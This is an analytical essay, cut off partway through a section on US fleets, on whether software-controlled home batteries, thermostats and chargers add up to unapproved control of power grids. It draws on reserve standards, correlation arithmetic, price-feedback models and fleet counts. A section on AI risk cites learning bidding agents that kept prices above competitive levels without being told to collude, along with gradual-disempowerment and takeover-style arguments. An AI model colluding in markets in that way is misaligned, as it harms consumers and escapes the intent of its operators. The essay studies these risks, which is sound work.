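# Whether algorithmic control of the power grid grows by adding up small devices without anyone approving it

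## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Home batteries, thermostats, car chargers and rooftop solar panels make up the grid edge, the part of the power system at or near the customer. Software now controls when many of these devices draw or supply power. The software often belongs to an aggregator, a firm that controls many small devices and offers their combined response to a market, a utility or the system operator (the body that keeps a whole grid in balance). A fleet that software runs like a single power station is called a virtual power plant.

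A single home battery might deliver 5 kilowatts, too little for a control room to notice. A hundred thousand of them acting together would deliver 500 megawatts (MW), the output of a mid-sized power station. Each household agreed by contract to its own part, but that doesn't settle whether anyone agreed to the combined 500 MW. One side holds that small automatic decisions are adding up to control over the power system that no regulator approved at that scale. The other holds that market rules, the devices' limits and people's ability to override them keep such control bounded.

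### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. Frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second, shows how closely they match. It is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in Texas. When a power station trips, the turbines and motors still spinning on the same grid give up some of their energy of motion to cover the gap, so they slow down and frequency falls. When a large block of demand disappears, they speed up and frequency rises. The energy stored in their motion is called inertia. *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis*, from Texas RE, the body that monitors reliability on the Texas grid, explains that inertia determines how fast frequency falls at first, and so how much time reserves have to act.

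Reserves are capacity that stands ready to raise or lower output. The *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the order in which they act. Containment reserves act first, typically within 30 seconds, and stop the fall in frequency, but leave it somewhat off 50 Hz. Restoration reserves then return it to 50 Hz. Part of this restoration is automatic, with a computer in the control centre reading the error every 4 to 10 seconds and sending out instructions. If frequency drops too far before the reserves take effect, relays cut off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system.

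Automatic control of a whole grid is not new, and neither side objects to it. They disagree about who set it up and with whose permission.

Grid operators cannot hold reserves against every possible failure, so they plan for the largest credible loss, which is the biggest sudden loss of generation or demand that their reserves are meant to cover. That makes it the obvious benchmark for the combined power of a fleet of small devices.

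According to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) from Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), NESO's policy is to secure the grid against the loss of any single registered unit, but to take no extra action to cover every case in which several fail together. Watt-Logic's blog post *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026) describes a forecasting error of 5.7 gigawatts (GW) as more than four times the reserve that NESO must hold against losing the largest single source. That implies a reserve below about 1.4 GW, but this figure is inferred from a secondary source and is good only for the order of magnitude. A larger loss, of about 1.8 GW, occurred on 14 March 2025, when three generating units failed almost at once. NESO now assumes that losses of this class occur 0.73 times a year, up from once in twenty years in its earlier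 studies.

Most of continental Europe runs as one synchronous grid, and its operators share the containment reserves. The reserves that ENTSO-E lists for 2025 total 3,157 MW, of which France provides 516 MW. This total is only a proxy for the size of a loss. The sizing rule is also changing. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* now refers to a probabilistic method that regulators approved in January 2025, and operators were still implementing it that December (ENTSO-E, *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee*, 2025).

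In Texas, grid frequency must stay at or above 59.3 Hz after a sudden loss of 2,750 MW of generation, according to Texas RE. The system operator, ERCOT, puts the threshold for a sudden loss of demand at 3,200 MW. Huang (2026) presented that threshold as a planning rule in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, but the rule was still a proposal in June 2026. Large computing sites prompted it, rather than thermostats. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identified four groups of large loads that could cause a loss above 3,200 MW. But losing a megawatt of car charging has much the same effect on frequency as losing a megawatt of computing.

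This comparison has no figure for eastern Australia. The grid operator there, AEMO, reviews risks of this kind in its *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026). The Australian evidence has to be judged on its own scale rather than by a number from a different grid.

The yardstick is a minimum standard, and a grid may exceed it. In 2025, generators and loads in Texas responded with an average of 2,127 MW for each 0.1 Hz of frequency deviation, about five times the 412 MW obligation. The yardstick also suits sudden changes better than slow ones. The 5.7 GW error that Watt-Logic describes was in forecasting demand. It was several times the reserve for a sudden loss, and the grid kept running, though Watt-Logic argues that an error that size would overwhelm it on a tight day. A fleet that responds gradually to the price over half an hour resembles a forecasting error more than a power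 station tripping.

### From a price to a battery

Suppose the evening price of electricity is about to jump and a battery in someone's garage is full. *Navigating the Physics of Virtual Power Plants* (Almassalkhi, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in deciding how to use devices like this battery. Its case studies come from EnergyHub, a company that sells the software, so they show what works when a vendor runs it.

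Control of the devices begins with an instruction or a price. A utility that wants less demand can decide not to send the instruction, and a market operator can reject the aggregator's bid. Nobody has a similar chance to refuse with a published price, because it isn't addressed to any particular battery or fleet.

The aggregator's software then calculates what the fleet should do. In an EnergyHub demonstration with about 60 electric cars, the software collected data from the vehicles every 15 minutes, drew up a charging plan for the whole group, and sent out the first step as start and stop commands. The aggregator could halt or cap the plan at this point. The utility also set a power limit for each group of cars that shared a piece of the network, but this limit was soft, and the software gave priority to a driver's need for a charged car in the morning when the two conflicted.

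How the signal reaches the devices depends on the design. In a top-down system, the operator broadcasts to every device at once. This can change the whole fleet's behavior quickly, but the operator has trouble verifying what each device did. In a bottom-up system, the devices send requests, a few at a time, and the operator's software accepts or refuses each one. A test in December 2021 ran 223 water heaters this way on about 25 requests a minute. Each action in this design needs approval before it happens, although the approval still comes from the aggregator.

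According to Almassalkhi and colleagues, virtual power plants today commonly operate without information about conditions on the local network, and deal with the utility only over programmes for reducing demand. The utility's cables carry the resulting power, but a system that would let it block actions by location is still a design for the future.

The battery comes last. Its inverter limits its power, and its stored energy limits how long it can run. A full 1 megawatt-hour battery can supply 1 MW for one hour or 0.1 MW for ten, and an empty one cannot discharge at all. The household can intervene by changing the settings in an app or leaving the programme. Payment depends on measured performance. In PJM, a large wholesale market in the eastern United States, a provider of fast balancing earns nothing for any hour in which its performance score is 75% or lower.

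All this takes seconds to minutes, which leaves a person almost no chance to stop a particular decision as it happens. Anyone who wants to stop one has to act beforehand, through a setting, a limit or a contract.

### Three claims inside one

An explicit grant is a decision by a regulator, legislature or system operator that a named party or class may exercise automatic control at a stated scale. Traditional reserves come close to the pure case. European regulators approve the method that sizes them, and in July 2026 they asked the EU agency ACER to decide how long providers with limited stores of energy must remain available during an alert (ACER, 2026). In Britain, NESO sought approval from the regulator, Ofgem, for its 2025 policy on frequency risk, which covers the whole grid. Ofgem would not approve the policy as it stood and directed NESO to supply more information.

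Authority by aggregation, by contrast, is power to move the whole system that arises because many small decisions, each permitted separately, add up without anyone approving the total. The claim that this is happening contains three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One requirement is that the total under automatic control be large enough to matter to the system. The relevant measure is coincident response, the power that changes at the same time when devices act. This can be much smaller than nameplate capacity, the maximum power for which manufacturers rate the devices. In simulations by Almassalkhi and colleagues, a fleet of 1,000 air conditioners cut demand by 3 MW for about two hours when every thermostat was raised by 2 °C. On a 30 °C day, no schedule of such changes could hold a cut of even 2 MW for three hours.

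The claim also requires coordination: devices have to shift their power use or output in the same direction at nearly the same time. If one battery discharges while a neighbour's charges, the two offset each other, and the combined load of a million devices running at different times can be smoother than the load of any one of them.

The third is that nobody approved control at that scale. This proves little by itself, since nobody approved the combined power of Britain's electric kettles either, and the grid still works. Missing approval matters only where the total is large and the devices act at the same time.

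Some of the dispute is also about what approval means. Suppose a regulator approves a tariff with a cheap rate from midnight, and a hundred thousand chargers start at midnight. Under the definition used here, that approval is an explicit grant only if the decision also states the scale of the automatic response. Someone who thinks that approving the cause amounts to approving the effect will reject the third claim whatever the documents show.

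### One controller or one signal

Devices can act at the same time for two different reasons. They may have a common controller, where one organisation's software commands them all. Or they may follow a common signal, such as a price, forecast or schedule, which many separate controllers respond to without anyone commanding the total.

A common controller is an identifiable firm. British law is about to call such firms load controllers, and the UK government's *Large load controllers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, proposes security duties for those that can control 300 MW or more. It describes a scenario in which malware disables the systems of a firm that manages about 500 MW, causing a sudden drop in demand across the country. Whether or not the scenario is realistic, a regulator would know which firm to contact, and could fine it, limit the size of its fleet or require it to apply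 for permission.

The same 500 MW could instead be spread over forty brands of charger that all wait for the same cheap hour. Each manufacturer is responsible for its own product and each household for its own car, while the exchange that publishes the price only reports what buyers and sellers bid. Nobody controls the combined 500 MW, so there is no obvious party whose control could be approved. A regulator could stagger the hours of a tariff or require chargers to start at random intervals, but those measures would change the price signal or the devices without authorising anyone to move 500 MW.

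Common controllers and common signals also carry different risks. One break-in or bad software update can misdirect a whole fleet under a common controller, though one command can also stop it. When devices share only a signal, an intruder has no single fleet to take over, but an operator also has no single command that would stop them all.

Real arrangements mix the two. For example, several aggregators may each command their own fleet while all optimising against the same market price. Almassalkhi and colleagues list as an open question how a utility should guard against several virtual power plants acting at once on the same part of the network.

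### The opposing view

One can accept that the fleets add up to a large total that no document approves, and still argue that control is bounded because no one has gained authority over the grid. Authority means being able to get one's way against resistance, which is present everywhere at the grid edge.

An aggregator that sells a response must deliver it, and the market withholds payment if it falls short. Software cannot discharge a flat battery, and it cannot keep an air conditioner off for long without the owner noticing. Households can change their settings or quit, network companies can impose limits, and the system operator has reserves that respond to an imbalance whatever its cause. On this view, market rules, device limits and overrides already check the system at every stage, so a ruling on the total would just add paperwork. Grids have always served millions of customers whose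 combined demand nobody authorised, and operators have managed by forecasting that demand and holding reserves.

The word "every" is the part most open to challenge. Each support limits a single device, household or firm. It is a factual question whether the supports also limit the combined total, and the answer may differ between controllers and signals. For example, a rule that punishes failure to deliver does not apply to a charger that only reads a price, because the charger has sold nothing to the market.

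### Findings that would move the argument

The best evidence for the claim about size would be a measured, simultaneous response by automatic devices that is comparable to the largest credible loss. Device counts are weaker evidence because nameplate capacity is only an upper limit on the response and a poor guide to the response on a given evening. But if even that limit were far below the largest credible loss, the claim would fail for that grid at that date, at least as a claim about sudden shocks.

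Simulations can show that a mechanism for coordination exists and how strong it would be under stated assumptions, but evidence that real devices behave that way has to come from operators' records. Such records would show demand or frequency jumping at the minute a price changes, or a fleet of devices dropping out when its platform fails. Meter data showing that responses are scattered, even under a shared price, would be strong evidence against coordination. A lack of incidents is weaker evidence against it while fleets are new.

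A single decision that stated the total amount of algorithmic control and approved it would refute the claim for the control it covered. Failing to find such a decision is weaker evidence, because the permission may be in a licence, a market rule or a connection agreement, and because a text that covers aggregators may not cover devices that respond to prices on their own.

The existence of an override, such as an off switch, is weak evidence for the opposing view. Much stronger evidence would show that households use it, that network companies can impose limits in time, and that operators can see what they would be limiting. An override that works for one home but fails when fifty thousand homes act in the same minute would support the claim.

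## Theory and simulation of how small decisions add up

Whether fifty thousand homes can disturb a grid depends on how much their devices act together, which basic statistics can quantify. A tendency to act together that is far too slight to notice in any two homes can dominate the behaviour of the whole fleet.

### The spread of a total

Suppose there are N devices, and each one's power draw has standard deviation s, which measures how far the draw typically strays from its average. The correlation between any two devices' draws, r, is 0 if knowing one draw doesn't help in guessing the other, and 1 if the two always rise and fall together.

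The square of the standard deviation is called the variance. The variance of a total equals the sum of the individual variances, plus a covariance of r × s² for every ordered pair of devices. There are N devices and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of the total = N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²

and the square root of that is

spread of the total = s × √(N + N(N − 1)r).

Suppose 100,000 home batteries each draw either 0 or 5 kilowatts (kW), with equal chance. Each battery's draw averages 2.5 kW and is always 2.5 kW above or below that average, so s is 2.5 kW. The fleet averages 250 MW whatever the correlation between batteries, but the spread around that average depends heavily on the correlation.

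| Correlation r | Spread of the fleet's total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 MW |
| 0.00001 | 1.1 MW |
| 0.001 | 7.9 MW |
| 0.01 | 25 MW |
| 0.1 | 79 MW |
| 1 | 250 MW |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by watching two garages, but it makes the fleet's spread more than 30 times as large as it would be if the batteries were independent. The effect is large because the correlation applies to every pair, and 100,000 batteries form almost ten billion ordered pairs. Shared variation exceeds individual variation once the correlation r is greater than 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of batteries. For this fleet, that threshold is about one in 100,000.

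Independent batteries would each have to draw 158 kW instead of 5 to produce a 25 MW spread. A proportional change in the size of each decision affects the spread more than the same change in correlation. Halving every battery's rating halves the spread, while halving the correlation cuts it by only about 30%. But a manufacturer sets the rating once, whereas a single message can raise the correlation from almost nothing to almost 1 without anyone installing anything.

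Correlation can also be slightly negative. If a coordinator lets one water heater start only when another stops, their changes in demand offset each other, and at r = −1/(N − 1) the total doesn't vary at all. So the same software that could cause sudden swings in a fleet's demand could also make that demand steadier than if the households acted independently.

A single average value of r in the formula can hide rare, large swings. Suppose the batteries act independently 99% of the time and all copy the same coin toss the other 1%. The correlation between any two is then 0.01 and the spread is 25 MW, as in the table. But the fleet usually strays by about 1 MW, and 1% of the time it strays by 250 MW. An engineer who prepared for three times the spread would be ready for 75 MW, less than a third of the largest swing.

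The formula also treats all variation as random, though some of it is predictable. If a hundred thousand chargers all start at midnight every night, an operator can learn the pattern and schedule generation to meet the demand. Synchronised behaviour is harder to manage when nobody has forecast it.

Even with perfect correlation, the batteries' ratings limit this fleet's jump to 500 MW. It would take 360,000 such batteries going from idle to full charging at once to match the 1.8 GW that Britain lost in March 2025, and 640,000 stopping at once to reach the 3,200 MW threshold proposed for Texas.

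### Devices that fall into step without a price

Thermostatically controlled devices that normally run independently can become synchronised if all their temperature settings change suddenly. An air conditioner or electric heater switches on at one edge of a narrow temperature band and off at the other. In a large and varied group, each unit is at a different point in its cycle. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) describes how the units' states are then uncorrelated and their combined load is nearly constant. When every unit's setting changes suddenly, all the running units may stop at once. They then drift back towards the edge of the new band together, so the total load swings up and down for some time.

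The rebound can be bigger than the original load. In a simulation in *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012), a fleet drawing a steady 60 MW received an order to switch off for ten minutes, and its load fell to zero. When the order ended, the load rose above 100 MW because many rooms had drifted outside their temperature band and needed cooling at the same time. A utility that looked only at those ten minutes would miss the larger change in load that followed.

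A fleet operator can avoid much of this by moving devices in groups. Almassalkhi and colleagues report a test in which EnergyHub divided about 10,000 real thermostats into groups and gave each group its own schedule of temperature changes. Total demand followed a chosen shape over an afternoon and evening, with the largest cut in the second of three hours. This method requires a common controller to assign the groups.

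Weather can synchronise devices without a controller or a price signal. *Large Electric Load Fluctuations* simulates electric heating in 1,000 energy-efficient houses, using records of clear February days in Paris. Because the sun shines through everyone's windows at the same time, a large share of the heaters switch on and off together. Ordinary, unconnected thermostats can therefore produce a correlated load. This matters for the claim about authority by aggregation because, when connected devices switch together, the connection isn't necessarily the cause.

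Thermostat schedules are a more plausible way for software to have this effect. In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Lee and Zhang of Cornell University used data donated by owners of Ecobee smart thermostats. Many of these thermostats automatically lower the temperature at night and raise it in the morning. According to Utility Dive, which quotes the paper, Lee and Zhang estimated a daily average morning peak in heating demand 40% higher than earlier studies had, and attributed the difference to homes reheating after the automated night-time setting.

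This is stronger evidence than a pure simulation because the thermostat behaviour is real. But the comparison is with other researchers' estimates, not with the same homes before they had smart thermostats. People who buy a smart thermostat and volunteer its data, as these owners did, may also heat their homes differently from other people. Lee's code library, *smart-heat*, is public, but repeating the analysis requires getting the data from Ecobee.

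The effect on the grid is also a projection. The morning peak would become a problem for the grid only if most of these homes heated with electricity, and Zhang told Utility Dive that it isn't one yet because heat pumps are still uncommon. Zhang also said that heat pumps starting in the same second can strain a small local network, but that a randomised delay easily fixes this. Demand from a whole region warming up between six and eight in the morning is harder to manage, according to Zhang, because a delay of a few minutes barely changes it.

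### How a price can amplify a swing

Unlike these devices, price-responsive consumers change the signal they respond to, because their response alters demand, which alters the price. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) worked out the conditions under which this loop settles down.

In their model, the system operator sets a price every five minutes. It doesn't know how consumers will react, so it predicts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of supplying that much. Consumers then adjust their demand in response to the price. The operator uses the new demand to set the next price, so each price reflects the cost of supplying the demand that the previous price produced.

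An example with illustrative numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that for each €1 increase in price, consumers use 50 MW less and generators supply 100 MW more. The price starts €10 above the level at which supply and demand balance, so consumers use 500 MW less than the balanced amount. The operator expects this lower use to continue, so the next price is €5 below the balancing price, where generators will supply that amount. Consumers then use 250 MW more than the balanced amount, which puts the next price €2.50 above the balancing price. The error halves and changes sign each time.

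If automatic batteries make consumers more responsive, so that they cut 120 MW for each €1, the same initial error of €10 becomes −€12, then +€14.40, then about −€17.30. The swings grow even though each household is doing exactly what the tariff encourages.

Stability depends on the ratio of consumers' responsiveness to generators', which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Roozbehani and colleagues measure responsiveness as elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. The market is stable if the ratio's maximum across all prices is below 1. Their upper bound on volatility is a constant divided by 1 minus this maximum, so the bound is five times as high at 0.9 as at 0.5, and fifty times as high at 0.99. Home batteries raise the ratio because they let a household change its purchases without changing how it lives.

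The condition guarantees stability when it holds, but a market with a ratio above 1 can still be stable. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary ratio is 2, and then prove the market stable with a generalised version of elasticity. This market is stable because part of its demand doesn't respond to price.

They also simulated a 24-hour period in which demand, before real-time pricing, was fixed and varied between roughly 2 and 6 GW. In one run they kept 7.5% of the fixed demand and made the rest respond to price. Prices became about 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing, and the authors call the system practically unstable. In another run they kept 70% of the fixed demand, and volatility rose by a factor of 2.33. The two runs also used different cost curves, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of participation alone. In further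 runs that varied participation directly, volatility grew with the share of demand that responded to price. The authors conclude that a small share of customers on real-time prices would not severely destabilise the system.

These results depend heavily on the operator's naive forecast, but more sophisticated forecasts gave only limited help. In the simulations, forecasts that combined several past intervals could stabilise an unstable market from every starting point only up to a ratio of about 1.05, though they could bring it back from small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3. All these forecasts still extrapolate past demand, without accounting for how consumers will react to the price the operator is about to publish. Accounting for that reaction is the obvious step for an operator that has seen a few swings.

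The consumers are simplified too. Each one chooses how much to use at the current price, regardless of what it used five minutes earlier, whereas a real battery that has just charged has less room to charge again. The model also leaves out congested lines and limits on generator output, and assumes that reserves are always sufficient. Some of these omissions make the grid look safer than it is, but ignoring batteries' earlier charging probably makes it look less safe. *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (2016) modelled consumers whose demand depends on past prices and past use, with unmet needs that build up until they buy. Penalising departures from the demand they needed to meet made the price converge faster on its equilibrium.

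### A million bargain hunters

*Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (Krause, Börries and Bornholdt, 2013) reports much larger swings from an even simpler model. Each of a million simulated consumers has a maximum price it will pay. When the market price falls to or below that maximum, the consumer buys one unit and lowers its maximum, since its need is satisfied for now. In any other time step, its maximum has a small chance (one in a thousand in the main run) of rising because its need has grown.

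Over ten million time steps, average demand was 979 units, but the peaks were more than a hundred times as high. The consumers didn't communicate with each other, but most had price limits below the usual price, so they waited, and a single unusually low price led many of them to buy at once. Only 0.14% of time steps had prices more than three standard deviations below average, but those steps accounted for 16% of all the electricity consumed. Waiting also saved individual consumers money, since they bought at an average price of 0.65 when the average market price was 1.

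The paper presents this as a warning that a power market may amplify fluctuations instead of dampening them. But the model hardly includes a market, because its prices don't move even when 100,000 simulated consumers all buy at once. Krause and colleagues drew the prices in advance from random processes and, in one test, used the history of the Dow Jones share index.

The model shows only that consumers with different limits, who never communicate, can produce very large synchronised peaks in response to a signal that doesn't adjust to their demand. A fixed night tariff is one such signal, but a wholesale price does adjust, or at least should.

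### What happens when the price moves in response

In *The overlooked price feedback*, the economist Lion Hirth (2026) searched more than 360 papers and found 18 simulations of how home batteries affect local grids. Almost all of them reported new peaks from batteries charging at the same time. Hirth objects that none of them let the batteries' own demand change the wholesale price.

Hirth then simulated German households on hourly wholesale prices, using 2025 data. With prices fixed in advance, synchronised charging created new local peaks once 15–20% of households had a battery, and at 50% the peak was 83% higher than with no batteries. When Hirth let prices rise as batteries charged, the same fleet lowered the local peak by 6%. If too many batteries charge at 3 a.m., the price at that hour rises, and it becomes cheaper to charge some of them at 2 or 4 a.m.

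Customers on real-time tariffs normally see tomorrow's prices today. Hirth argues that tomorrow's charging can still affect those prices because retailers anticipate it. A retailer that ignores its customers' batteries buys too little electricity for the cheap hours and has to pay for the shortfall afterwards. If retailers are careless, traders can profit by correcting their mistakes.

A companion paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), calculates the size of these peaks. If prices don't respond, every battery on a street charges at full power in the cheapest hours. The new peak is then the other load in those hours plus the combined rating of the batteries. Fifty batteries of 4 kW would add 200 kW.

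If prices do respond, the national fleet of flexible devices fills the night-time trough in residual load (demand minus wind and solar output) until all the hours in which it charges have the same price. If the trough is V-shaped, the fleet fills it to a depth of √(gE), where E is the energy the fleet stores that night and g is how steeply residual load rises on each side (Hirth uses r, which already stands for correlation here). Each street contributes to that depth in proportion to its share of the stored energy.

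In Hirth's base case, E is 136 gigawatt-hours (GWh), including 76 GWh in home batteries. The street's 50 batteries hold 400 kilowatt-hours. If g is 5 GW per hour, a value chosen only for illustration, the depth is about 26 GW and the street's charging peaks at about 77 kW instead of 200 kW. A bigger inverter would not change that peak, because the inverter's rating no longer sets it.

This is a good reply to the fear of overloaded street transformers, but a much weaker one to the claim that small devices can move the whole system. In the same illustration, the country's home batteries together would still be drawing about 15 GW at the bottom of the trough. Price feedback spreads that demand over the night and keeps it orderly, but doesn't make it small. If retailers misjudged it by a fifth, the error would be 3 GW. It would build up over hours, but a grid needs reserves for slow errors too.

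Hirth acknowledges the argument's weak point. If all the batteries are identical and every hour in the trough costs the same, the price doesn't determine which battery charges when. If one hour becomes very slightly cheaper, all the batteries move to it. Once retailers learn to expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries move again. Hirth's simulations avoid the problem by computing the balanced outcome directly and assuming that households implement it. They therefore show that a balanced outcome exists, but provide little evidence about whether a real market would reach it or keep jumping around it in the way Roozbehani and colleagues describe.

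Real batteries differ in size and owners differ in habits, which should help the market settle, but identical software makes settling harder. Contracts that let a retailer operate the batteries directly would remove the problem, because the retailer could assign each battery's hours, but the retailer would then control batteries that previously only responded to a common signal.

Peaks can also reappear where batteries cluster in a few affluent suburbs. They appear under any tariff with hours fixed in advance, because a cheap rate that starts at midnight stays cheap however many chargers switch on. A single street is too small to move the national price, so the fixed-price calculation is correct for a street that adopts batteries well before everyone else.

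*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) reports 913 simulations of one rural network with a 250 kVA transformer. With electric cars in 30% of homes and heat pumps in 30%, households that each minimised their own costs loaded the transformer to 253% of its rating, more than three times the peak when the same cars charged at random times. Scheduling all the devices centrally to minimise the peak removed every overload caused by demand. The prices came from 208 real weeks between 2022 and 2025, so the simulated devices couldn't influence them. The result is credible for one early-adopting village, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate it to every village in the country.

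### Devices that learn

The devices in these models mostly follow fixed rules or calculate the best response to a known price. Devices controlled by models fitted to data might learn to stagger their electricity use, or might learn to bunch it in new ways. Researchers study this with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs adjust their behaviour by trial and error, each to increase its own reward.

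Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, let such agents schedule household appliances when the price rises with total demand. They compared the results across 130 test days with a central plan that minimised everyone's combined costs. With six agents, the highest cost under independent learning was more than double the highest under the central plan.

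In one example, two households both want to run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. If both do so, each pays $500. If one waits until the second half of the day, their total falls from $1,000 to $800, but the one that waits bears $550 of it, including $300 for inconvenience, so neither will volunteer. Even a one-hour delay would raise a household's cost to $505. More intelligence wouldn't fix this, because both households already fully understand the situation.

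Households could do better by taking turns over many days, and Perera and colleagues encouraged this by giving agents an extra reward when cooperation lowered costs. A household could adopt such an agent without being at a structural disadvantage, but in some settings households that didn't adopt it gained more than those that did.

*PowerMarketJax* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,200 households with solar panels and a battery trade with one another every 15 minutes. To understand what the learning agents were doing, the paper assigned a growing number of households a fixed schedule, charging from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharging from 18:00 to 22:00. A household following this schedule alone gained about €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as more households followed it, and became a loss once about 210 to 240 did, which is at most one in five.

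This is Hirth's price feedback at the scale of a neighbourhood. As more households make the same trade, the profit that attracted them disappears. Under one learning method, only some of the households traded this way. When the agents shared a single learned policy, none of them did. The paper suggests that shared policies make it harder to learn outcomes that require households to behave differently from one another. That is a reason to worry about one manufacturer putting identical learning software in every battery, though the identical agents here did too little rather than all charging at once.

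Designers can also build coordination into the system. *Optimization without Future Compromises?* (2025) gave agents a system-wide goal alongside their own goals and tested them on data from a smart-grid demonstration in the Pacific Northwest. Their combined cost was about 36% lower than with a standard learning method. In *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision*, Dong, Zhang and Strbac (2022) reduced the overall peak in demand by having households repeatedly revise their heating schedules while each still pursued its own savings. Both schemes require someone to design the coordination and persuade households to use it.

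Learning could also produce coordination that nobody wants. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, found cases in which learning programs that bid in a simulated market kept profits above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. That market had a few large bidders rather than a million thermostats, but the finding might apply to aggregators if a handful of them came to dominate a market.

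Simulations of hostile control model an intruder commanding many appliances at once. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, reported serious failures when demand changed by between roughly 1% and 30%, depending on the grid model. Bing Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) with a model of a large North American grid that included its protective equipment. The modeled grid sometimes split or cut off some customers, but it withstood a wide variety of such attacks without a general blackout. The low end of the range therefore reflects particular models more than grids in general.

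### Accumulation without a decisive step

AI risk researchers have argued more broadly that harm or power can build up without any single step looking decisive. Four works make this argument in different ways, and some apply to the grid edge better than others.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse. The accumulative kind requires each disruption to leave lasting damage. A battery's decisions mostly don't, because a battery that discharges tonight has to recharge before it can do anything else, so repeated discharging doesn't increase the power it can supply later.

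The number of devices does accumulate, and perhaps so does the grid's reliance on them. If operators let other reserves close because batteries are doing the same work, each closure looks reasonable, but the grid becomes harder to run without the batteries. That would fit Kasirzadeh's pattern, though the lasting change would come from decisions about power stations and reserves. The models of battery behaviour do not establish that this is happening.

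In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, human influence could shrink even if no AI system seizes power. The influence they describe has no obvious limit, but a fleet of batteries is limited by its devices' ratings and stored energy. Smarter software can use that capacity better but can't increase it, so expanding the fleet's capacity requires someone to buy more devices.

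This is probably the best theoretical point for the opposing view, but it limits the total only at a given date, not permanently. The limit rises with every sale, and a limit of several gigawatts would not reassure an operator whose largest credible loss is smaller.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among many AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination applies to the grid almost unchanged, because it doesn't require anyone's power to grow. Perera's two households miscoordinate with two fixed 5 kW appliances. Collusion better describes what Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found among bidders.

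*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) comes closest to applying the general argument to homes. It describes a hypothetical open power market in which agents trade on behalf of households. A slightly optimistic forecast of renewable output sets off trading that moves the price, and the price change encourages more trading until a speculative bubble forms. The account is conceptual, and its analogy with financial markets is weak for batteries, because a speculator can keep buying a rising asset for as long as credit lasts, but a home battery is full after a few hours. The bubble could be larger if the agents traded contracts for future delivery, because the devices' ratings would then no longer limit it.

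The argument from accumulation therefore holds in a weaker form. Small permitted decisions can add up to a large effect that nobody chose, but the effect has a calculable maximum, and most of it disappears when the batteries are full. The argument also shows only that there is an effect, which on the opposing view does not establish authority if nobody can choose the outcome of the synchronised response.

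### What models cannot settle

The formula for a fleet's spread takes r as an input, while the simulations calculate it from assumptions about who is on which tariff, whether cars are plugged in and how closely the software follows the price. A real fleet is most likely to differ from the simulations in these assumptions.

An investigator could estimate the missing correlation by solving the formula for it and using meter data. If the batteries in the worked example had a combined spread of 10 MW, the average correlation between them would be about 0.0016. The investigator would need separate estimates for the minutes around a price change, since the average can be low even if the batteries behave almost identically at a few moments.

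Hirth's formula reproduces simulated peaks to within a few percent, but this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent models would be. Hirth also built the simulations, and both they and the formula assume that retailers correctly anticipate their customers' behavior. Only records from a market with many price-responsive batteries could show how often retailers misjudge that behavior, and by how much.

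Models provide no evidence on whether anyone approved the total. Neither Roozbehani's feedback loop nor Hirth's equilibrium includes a regulator, so both would give the same numbers if a government had authorised every megawatt.

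## How much power automatic fleets now control

A model can calculate how far a fleet's power would swing, but applying the result to a real grid requires a count of the devices in the fleet. Most counts come from announcements that the companies running the fleets publish for customers and investors, and these companies don't all count the same thing.

Some totals give nameplate capacity, and others give enrolled capacity, which is the response a company expects from the devices signed up to its programmes. Enrolled capacity falls between nameplate capacity and coincident response.

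### The American fleets

*Let's dig a little deeper into virtual power plants (VPPs)* (2026), a January interview, gives two different sizes for EnergyHub. Roberts introduced the company as managing over 1.8 million devices and more than 2 GW. Its chief executive, Seth Frader-Thompson, replied that the number had just risen sharply. EnergyHub had finished 2025 with about 1.9 million devices, and its December purchase of Resideo Grid Services added another 650,000. Frader-Thompson put the capacity of the resulting total, about 2.5 million devices, at about 3.5 GW. EnergyHub's purchase notice also gives more than 2.5 million devices, on a platform that over 120 utilities use, but no figure for power.

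The 3.5 GW figure is an update to the earlier 2 GW figure, but the purchase may not explain the whole increase. The old fleet averaged about 1.1 kW per device, while the 700,000 extra devices would have to average about 2 kW each to supply another 1.5 GW. The 2 GW figure may have been out of date, or more of the extra devices may belong to large customers.

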